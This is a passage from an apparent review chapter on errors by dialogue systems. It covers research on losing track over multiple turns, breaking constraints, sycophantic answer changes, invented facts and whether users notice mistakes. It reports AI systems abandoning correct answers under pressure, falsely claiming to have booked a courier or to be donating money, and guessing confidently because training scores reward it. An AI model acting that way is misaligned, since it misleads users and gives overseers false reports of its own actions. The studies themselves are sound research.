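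### Answering before the user has finished

Large language models read the whole conversation, including the user's side, which might make such changes easy to track. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested how well they combine information that arrives in stages. The researchers split each of 600 instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the models also received each full instruction in a single message. Each of the fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each setting, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

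In one of the arithmetic problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The user mentions the melting last, so a model that answers before then will calculate 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. Since 8 snowballs melt every hour, the model should then discard that result and calculate 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours. If it adjusts the first answer instead, it may keep part of a calculation that assumed no melting.

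Performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the instructions came in pieces, in separate messages. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message achieved 95 per cent of their original performance, so rewording did not cause the drop. The researchers varied the number of pieces for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and both did worse with as few as two turns. Translation, where a model can handle each new piece separately, showed no such loss.

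The models became less reliable as well as less capable. The researchers measured aptitude as the 90th-percentile score over repeated attempts at the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. With the same instruction, a model's good and bad conversations differed by an average of about 50 points out of 100. Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but in conversations it stayed at around 30, because one different word in an early turn can change everything that follows.

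Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. GPT-4o scored 93.0 on complete instructions and 59.1 on instructions split across several turns. When every turn restated all the earlier pieces, it scored 65.3. A single restatement at the end raised the score to 76.6, but a real system can't predict which turn will be the last.

These scores measure task failure, which doesn't always involve a contradiction. But a model that keeps an early assumption despite the user's later messages can both fail the task and contradict the conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what users mean and what models infer, not a lack of ability. They also report that a method based on this explanation recovers much of the lost performance. The high scores on complete instructions fit the explanation too. Why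 the system failed matters less to a customer than whether it recovers.

### How earlier replies affect later ones

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, the weakest of the five.

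The study mainly tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its later ones worse. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the last reply again. If earlier mistakes were making the last reply worse, removing them should improve it.

Replacing the model's earlier replies with a single word raised the mean score only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to issue commands to other software and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where the earlier replies may have contained useful drafts. On tasks with a right or wrong result, the change made 51 per cent of the failed conversations succeed and 15 per cent of the successful ones fail. Shorter input does not explain the benefit,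 because in a subset of 264 conversations, filler of the same length as the original replies worked just as well as a single word.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This probably overstates how often one bad reply was responsible, because each conversation had a poor score to begin with and got about six attempts, and results varied even at a temperature of zero. The researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, and only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. A real user would also have written different messages after different replies.

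Wiping the history is therefore a crude remedy. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tried to find and remove only the mistaken parts. In their example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m., so every flight it then offers is wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant can't tell from the rejection which recorded requirement is wrong.

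Their system, Loci, assigns a probability b(x) to each flight x the user might actually want, based on the recorded requirements and the rejection. A requirement's chance of being wrong is then the total probability of the flights it rules out:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), over all flights x that requirement i excludes

If flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.7, the "before 6 p.m." requirement has a 0.7 chance of being wrong. Loci deletes a requirement when this chance is high, asks the user to confirm it when the chance is moderate, and otherwise keeps it. In open-ended conversations in four domains, Loci needed 46 to 79 per cent fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative tested.

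### Constraints that the model can still recite

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models that break a rule the user set earlier have forgotten it. Kruthof gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints. Over the next few turns, a scripted user pressed for improvements with messages such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints.

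The models restated the constraints with an average accuracy of 97 per cent, but their final proposals often violated them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations in which a model could restate the constraints but did not fully follow them ranged from 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 93 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42 to 99 per cent.

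The judges disagreed so widely that the exact rates deserve little weight. Most of the lapses were mild, as in 91 per cent of the cases Opus identified, the model stretched a constraint without breaking it outright. Human raters, who did not know which model or condition they were rating, provide firmer evidence. They found a real violation in 8 per cent of proposals written in one go and 37 per cent of those written under pressure.

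The user's messages are partly responsible, because a request to "add one more component" can conflict with a budget set at the start. But the request doesn't replace the budget, which the user never withdrew, and the model didn't mention the conflict. Tang and colleagues define good behaviour here as keeping to the earlier instruction and raising any real conflict with the user. Asking the models to reflect on the brief partway through reduced the lapses in some but not in others, as might be expected if the models had never lost track of the constraints.

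This kind of failure is hard to spot. Kruthof points out that a plan that exceeds its budget still reads as complete, whereas faulty code fails a test.

### Changing an answer when the user objects

A model that abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" without giving any new information is showing sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. According to earlier research summarised in *Not One Belief* (2026), this tendency comes partly from training on human preferences, because people tend to reward agreement.

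A model that admits it has changed its answer has not contradicted itself, but it can still mislead the user. Suppose delivery really was free, and the assistant answers Maria's "Are you sure?" with "Sorry, it costs £6". She can't distinguish this false correction from a genuine one, so she doesn't know which answer to believe.

Whether objections do more harm than good depends on how often the model was right to begin with. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) separates the cave rate k, the share of right answers that become wrong, from the correction rate c, the share of wrong answers that become right. If a model starts with accuracy a, an objection changes it by

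c(1 − a) − ka

Questioning every answer raises accuracy when the initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Above that point it lowers accuracy, and the loss grows as a rises. Suppose a model corrects 30 per cent of its wrong answers and abandons 10 per cent of its right ones. The break-even point is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. At an initial accuracy of 70 per cent, questioning every answer gains 2 percentage points. At 90 per cent it loses 6, even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

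*Room to Reconsider* found that the effect of an objection on Qwen models' accuracy depended on how long the reply could be. When the model had only 96 tokens to respond, accuracy stayed flat or fell by up to 2.6 points. With 1,024 tokens, it rose by between 3.8 and 5.7 points, presumably because the model had space to work through the question again. In *Not One Belief*, empty challenges spoiled correct answers but did not repair wrong ones. Reply length might explain why the two results differ, though the models and questions could matter just as much. A customer-service chat that favours short replies would be closer to the 96-token condition.

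Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show that no single number describes how a model responds to a user's objection. They replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven leading models and compared each result with a copy that left out the objection, because a model may change its answer when asked again even if nobody objects. The models most easily swayed by a user who asserted the opposite answer were not the ones most easily swayed by a user who only expressed doubt, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Models were also several times more likely to change their answers on questions where they had been nearly undecided.

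### Different answers in different conversations

A system can also be inconsistent without contradicting anything in the dialogue history. Maria might ask about the guarantee on Monday and again in a new chat on Friday, and get two different answers. Each conversation would look consistent by itself, so neither she nor a contradiction detector would find the conflict without comparing the two.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every repeated try.

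Ordinary, independent errors are enough to produce a drop of this size. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time, it will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89 per cent of the time. A shop that uses a model to answer the same question for thousands of customers will therefore give some of them a wrong answer, even if the model looks nearly perfect in a single test. The exam is a weaker guide to how often this would happen in a text chat, because 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a picture.

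## Inventing facts

Detecting an invented fact means checking something outside the conversation, and what to check depends on what the statement is about.

| The false statement is about | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The wrong date for an election | Public sources |
| The organisation's rules | Maria's five-year guarantee | The shop's terms |
| The system itself | "I have the same kettle at home" | Knowing that the speaker is a program |
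| An action it has not taken | "I've booked a courier for Friday" | The courier's bookings |

Invented rules matter most in customer service, where the organisation may be held responsible for them. A false report of an action can be just as harmful, because Maria will wait at home on Friday for a courier who isn't coming. A dialogue system books a courier by generating a command that another program carries out. It generates the sentence telling Maria about the booking separately, and can do so whether or not the command went through. Training on transcripts of human agents would encourage this mistake, since the transcripts typically contain the agent's "I've booked that for you" but not the clicks that made the booking.

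### Sentences that are true only from a person

False claims that a system makes about itself have a similar origin. A network that learns from human conversations learns sentences that were true of the people who typed them. The PersuasionForGood dataset, for example, contains 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. Some persuaders set an example by promising to give money themselves, a tactic called self-modelling. A typical line is "I think I'll donate a bit of my money to Save the Children, $2." A chatbot that generates this line is making a promise it can't keep, because it has no money.

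Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, trained a chatbot on 300 of these conversations and tested two versions of it. They print four complete conversations, and the chatbot says "I am going to donate a bit of my money to Save the Children" in all four. It also claims in one of them to have helped a child in need earlier that year.

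The chatbot learned these sentences by imitation, and its design made them appear so regularly. Chen and colleagues gave it an ordered list of tactics that included self-modelling and telling a personal story. Training penalised it for producing the wrong type of sentence, but not for producing a sentence that is false when it comes from a program.

The checks described so far would not catch such a claim either, because it repeats nothing, contradicts nothing else in the conversation, and concerns the chatbot's finances, which no encyclopedia covers. To block the claim, the program would need a description of what the chatbot is and can do. Alternatively, the operator could make the promise true by donating $2 for each conversation.

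One user replied, "You encourage me to get into the habit of donating as well." This shows how the false promise could influence users, though it was a single polite remark and not a donation. The 108 participants were students in a course on language processing, and they knew they were talking to a chatbot. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the chatbot "was dishonest" was only 2.14 for one version and 1.91 for the other. The survey did not ask about the promise, so the students may have missed it or treated it as a figure of speech.

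### Why rare facts go wrong

A network copies some false statements from its training text, which contains plenty of mistakes. Later training removes some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a network would produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true.

Kalai and colleagues base their argument on the difference between facts that follow a pattern and facts that don't. A large network rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a million birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

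The proof turns the language model into a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones. Half of the test statements are valid and half are plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's own error rate then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur. It is usually small after the first stage of training, which rewards accurate probabilities.

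Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model always names a date. The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the classifier's threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test set. With δ = 0, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.997. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

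The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. Similarly, naturalists who see many species only once during a survey have probably missed many others. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This result applies to the model after the first stage of training. A small shop's guarantee may appear on one web page or none, so a model that answers from memory has much the same problem with it as with an obscure birthday.

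Researchers disagree about whether invented facts are inevitable. The 2024 paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which Cossio summarises, proves that for any computable language model there is some set of correct answers that it will fail to match, however much it trains. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a system that never invents anything. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else.

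The two results are compatible because they define errors differently. The 2024 proof allows exactly one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" usually counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid answer. The difference matters to customers because "I don't know" prompts them to look up the terms, whereas an invented guarantee does not.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

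Kalai and colleagues argue that later stages of training, which could teach a model to admit ignorance, often teach it to guess instead, because developers want high scores on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

Under such scoring, guessing always wins. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while an honest "I don't know" earns zero. A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. With +1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", an answer that has probability p of being right scores on average

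p − 3(1 − p)

An answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right scores an average of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80 per cent, the average is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75 per cent.

With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 0.9, for example, means a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions of every major test, so that a model can adjust to it. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

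The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues compare these results, and the last row of the table applies the −3 penalty to them.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions with a −3 penalty | −56 | −201 |

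The o4-mini model looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, and it does far worse with the penalty. Both models' totals with the penalty are negative, so either would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything.

The arithmetic makes a strong case against accuracy-only scoring, but it is weaker as an explanation of why today's models invent facts, since Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring and compare the results. Human ratings during training can also encourage invention. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model gets a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance.

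A penalty also helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, and some evidence suggests it can. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models judged their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterwards. A model may therefore contain information about how likely it is to be right even when its reply sounds certain.

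### Invented facts over several turns

Most tests of factual accuracy use single questions with short answers. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer conversations on subjects where details are hard to find. They wrote 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Except in programming, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim.

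An automated judge then checked the citations by splitting each reply into claims, searching the web for the cited sources and reading their full text, including PDFs. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist as described or did not fully support what the model said about it. Admissions of uncertainty did not count as hallucinations. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations from each subject other than programming and sampled up to five claims per reply. For programming, they used all 200 conversations and counted a whole reply as hallucinated if it installed, imported or called something that did not exist.

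| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

A true claim fails the test if its citation gives the wrong year or if the source supports it only in part, so the 60 per cent rate for Opus 4.5 is not the share of its claims that were false. Fan and colleagues also chose difficult material. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

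On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97 per cent of the time about whether a source existed and 88 per cent of the time about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other on 93 per cent of claims for both questions. All the sampled claims came from research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

The comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute rates. Larger and newer models had lower rates. Without reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 71.8 per cent and its successor GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8 per cent. The tested models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but made no real difference to DeepSeek's model. More reasoning did not always help, partly because longer replies contain more claims that can be wrong. Temperature has a large effect on loops but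 had almost none here. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0 per cent at a temperature of zero and 59.6 per cent at one.

In the three subjects that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the dialogue history. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in its first replies and repeated 34 of them (20 per cent) later. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4 per cent).

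These low figures suggest that repeated references explain only part of the increase. An invented detail can also mislead a model without its reference reappearing, and the follow-up questions may have been harder. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* blanked out earlier replies, but Fan and colleagues did not, so they can't separate these explanations. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. Questions often narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left less room for invention.

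A smaller experiment supports the argument about rare facts. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item did not exist. Fan and colleagues explain that an invented title does not appear in the training text, while an obscure real one appears just enough to make a guess worthwhile. A customer's question about a small but real shop is probably similar to the questions about obscure real items.

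### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the program searches a set of documents or the web before generating a reply and adds the passages it finds to the network's input. If Maria's assistant had received the sentence "The guarantee runs for one year and excludes breakage", it would only have had to restate it, which is much easier than recalling a rare fact.

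A shop could instead train the network further on the shop's own rules. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which simple training on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them. Retrieval avoids this problem and lets the shop update a document the day a rule changes.

Retrieval works very well for short questions with well-documented answers. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1 per cent on SimpleQA. About 3 per cent of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement. Longer answers are harder to get right. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separately counted sources that did not exist as described and sources that did not support the claim.

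| Model | Faulty reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the faulty references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims and nearly a third of Opus 4.5's still went beyond what the source supported. Checking only that a cited paper exists would not catch these errors. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA and gave its details correctly, but claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

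Part of the problem is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude cited more encyclopedias, which probably explains some of the difference between them. A shop can avoid this obstacle by supplying its terms as plain text.

A chatbot can summarise a source faithfully and still give false information if the source is wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often gave false information because they cited websites that were wrong, and AI appeared to have helped write some of those sites.

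The search may also find nothing useful, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model will still tend to guess then if its training rewarded guessing. No document can show whether a chatbot has donated $2 or booked a courier. For that, the program needs the result of the command itself, and ideally a rule that blocks "I've booked it" until the courier's system has confirmed the booking.

### Chatbots' answers about voting

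Election rules are a demanding test of systems already in public use because they vary by place and change with each election. Answers about them are also easier to judge than the contested political claims that arise in persuasion, since a registration deadline is either right or wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The story drew on a study in which the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools.

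Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that in October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

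Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The test did not measure how many voters received a wrong answer, which depends on what people ask and which chatbot they use.

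ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) reports a similar rate in another test, with 6 per cent of answers to general questions in English inaccurate and another 6 per cent outdated. A further 16 per cent were incomplete or unclear. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

Results on narrower questions can be much better. CyberScoop reported on a study in which two models made no errors in 2026 follow-up tests covering Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primary elections for governor were incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time. An incomplete list may contain no false statements, so it would not count as an invented fact, but it will still misinform a voter who takes it for the whole ballot.

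## Which errors users notice

An error can lower trust only if the user notices or suspects it. For example, a voter who mistakes a chatbot's incomplete list of candidates for the full ballot has no reason to trust the chatbot less. Whether users notice or suspect an error depends largely on what they can compare the reply with.

### Three ways of noticing

A user can check a reply against the conversation, their own knowledge, or something else, such as a website, a contract or later events.

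| Compare the reply with | Repetition | Contradiction | Invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Catches it | Catches it, if the user remembers the earlier statement | Catches it only if the system also said something incompatible |
| The user's own knowledge | No help | May show which statement is false | Catches it, if the user already knows the answer |
| An outside check | No help | Can show which statement is false | Catches it, if the source is right |

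Maria would have noticed the error if her assistant had claimed to own the same kettle, because she knows that a program cannot own one. But nothing she knows conflicts with the claim of a five-year guarantee. Unless she reads the shop's terms, she may learn that the claim is false only when a lid breaks in the second year and the shop refuses to replace it.

Comparing a reply with what was said earlier is easier in a text chat, where users can scroll up, than in a phone call. Users can check a reply against their own knowledge without effort, but only on familiar subjects. Checking an outside source takes time, and users who suspect nothing have little reason to do it.

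### Errors and ratings in open chat

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) measured how often chatbots made various errors and which errors best predicted users' ratings. In the study, 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each. The conversations averaged 30 messages, about half of them from the chatbot, and the students rated the quality of each of their conversations from 1 to 5. All four chatbots predate 2023. One was the version of BlenderBot that ranks contradictory replies lower.

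Annotators who had not taken part in the conversations then marked whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user, contradicting the user or getting a fact wrong. Finch and colleagues call this method ABC-Eval. Each annotator first had to practise on three conversations per task and do well on the last.

Repetition, self-contradiction and contradiction of the user each appeared in roughly 5 per cent of replies. At that rate, if errors were independent, a conversation with 15 chatbot replies would have a 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of containing at least one error of a given one of these types. Violations of common sense appeared in 15 to 20 per cent of replies. One of the four chatbots, Blender2, got encyclopedic facts wrong in less than 1 per cent of its replies.

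Two annotators had labelled some of the conversations separately. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, used 1,634 of these replies to compare people with automatic detectors. Their figures also show how well the annotators agreed with each other, measured by F1:

F1 = 2 × (replies both flagged) / (replies the first flagged + replies the second flagged)

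If two annotators each flag 100 replies and agree on 44 of them, F1 is 0.44. The table combines these figures with the results on students' ratings.

| Error | Replies flagged, of 1,634 | Agreement between annotators (F1) | How well it predicted the student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate repetition | 129 | 0.59 | Substantially |
| Contradicting itself | 101 | 0.44 | Substantially |
| Contradicting the user | 151 | 0.49 | Substantially |
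| Wrong encyclopedic or expert fact | 122 | 0.68 | Poorly |
| Violating common sense | 333 | 0.56 | Among the best predictors |

This is roughly the pattern to expect if students marked conversations down for errors they could see. They could notice repetition and contradiction from the conversation itself, and violations of common sense from everyday knowledge. In one conversation, a user said they had no trip planned and the chatbot replied, "Have a wonderful trip!" But a student may not have known when the chatbot got a date or a record producer wrong.

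Alternatively, students may have noticed the wrong facts but not cared, since nothing in a casual chat depended on them. The ratings can't separate the two explanations, because they don't record which errors students noticed.

Ordinary users are least able to notice wrong facts, yet trained annotators agreed most about these errors, presumably because a reference work can settle them. The annotators agreed least about self-contradiction, which often depends on how one reads two sentences.

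Newer systems seem to make a different mix of errors. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, a 2025 study of 400 real conversations with language models, found errors in 251 of 800 replies. It classes 157 of these as conflicts with facts, 85 as conflicts with the user's input and only 9 as conflicts with earlier context. Factual conflicts made up 63 per cent of the errors, whereas annotators of the older chatbots flagged about twice as many contradictions as wrong facts. The comparison is rough because the newer conversations averaged only two replies each, which left little to contradict, and because people ask language models for information more often than they ask chat companions. But if the shift is real, a larger share of today's errors are ones that users can't detect from the conversation alone.

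### Missing errors that are in plain sight

Users also miss errors that they could find without any outside knowledge. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted violations of the requirements in some of a language model's replies. Participants said they had noticed the specific problem in 50 per cent of the faulty replies, or 73 per cent counting those where they only suspected that something was wrong. When they asked for changes, they named the problem in only 38 per cent.

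Participants whose system asked clarifying questions before replying noticed the specific problem in 40 per cent of faulty replies, which was not significantly different from 50 per cent. However, they named only 23 per cent of the violations related to a clarifying question, compared with 37 per cent of the others. They also accepted more of the paragraphs that contained the related violations. This may be because people assume the system has dealt with a point once it has asked about it. If Maria's assistant asks which day suits her and then books the wrong one, she may check the day less carefully than if it had never asked.

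### Misleading signs of accuracy

In interviews and surveys, people describe the errors they caught, so these studies provide little evidence about the ones they missed. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) concludes that students identify obvious errors in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects, where they most need help. It links the missed errors partly to the confident style of AI replies.

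The survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that 68 per cent of participants had experienced hallucinations, 18 per cent said they had not and 14 per cent were unsure. One of the unsure participants said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18 per cent who reported no experience may also have been affected without noticing. Among those who had noticed hallucinations, 58 per cent named poor content quality as the main sign, which only helps users detect errors that make an answer visibly worse.

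Users miss many errors because they don't look wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that users assume an answer that "sounds right" is right, especially when they are short of time, and that phrases such as "I am sure" increase their trust. In people, fluency and confidence are some evidence of knowledge, because someone who is guessing often hesitates or gives a muddled explanation. But a dialogue generator writes a false sentence about a five-year guarantee by the same process as a true one, and just as fluently.

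### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Each person answered three questions, including whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but could not search the web themselves.

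ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and the participants' final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in 9 of those. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer and 5.97 when they accepted a right one. There are too few cases to give a reliable rate, but they show that people can accept an error with high confidence.

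Inconsistency sometimes alerted participants to a possible error. One participant saw ChatGPT date Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, sent three more rounds of questions and arrived at the right answer. In the second part of the session, participants repeated the tasks with prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, although a system can also repeat a false answer.

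Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance, varying whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources. Participants got no feedback. The main measure of reliance was how often a participant's final answer agreed with Theta's.

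| Theta's reply | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The comparisons between rows are more useful.

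Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 out of 7 and for wrong answers at 5.51, so they evidently couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Explanations also reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65 to 28 per cent.

Sources worked better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened a source for a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when they ignored the links. People who chose to click may already have been more careful or suspicious, but most still got the question wrong. This was also a favourable test, because the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Kim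 and colleagues warn that poor sources could make a false reply look trustworthy, and some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made a reply more credible.

Three of the experiment's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7 per cent of the inconsistent replies, compared with 83.3 per cent of the wrong but consistent ones, which suggests that contradictions make some people doubt an answer. The contradictions arose by chance in the replies to three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

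### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

Theta gave one fixed reply per question. In a real conversation, users can learn more about a system's reliability by objecting, asking for reasons and seeing how it responds. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can use such conversations to recognise an unreliable adviser.

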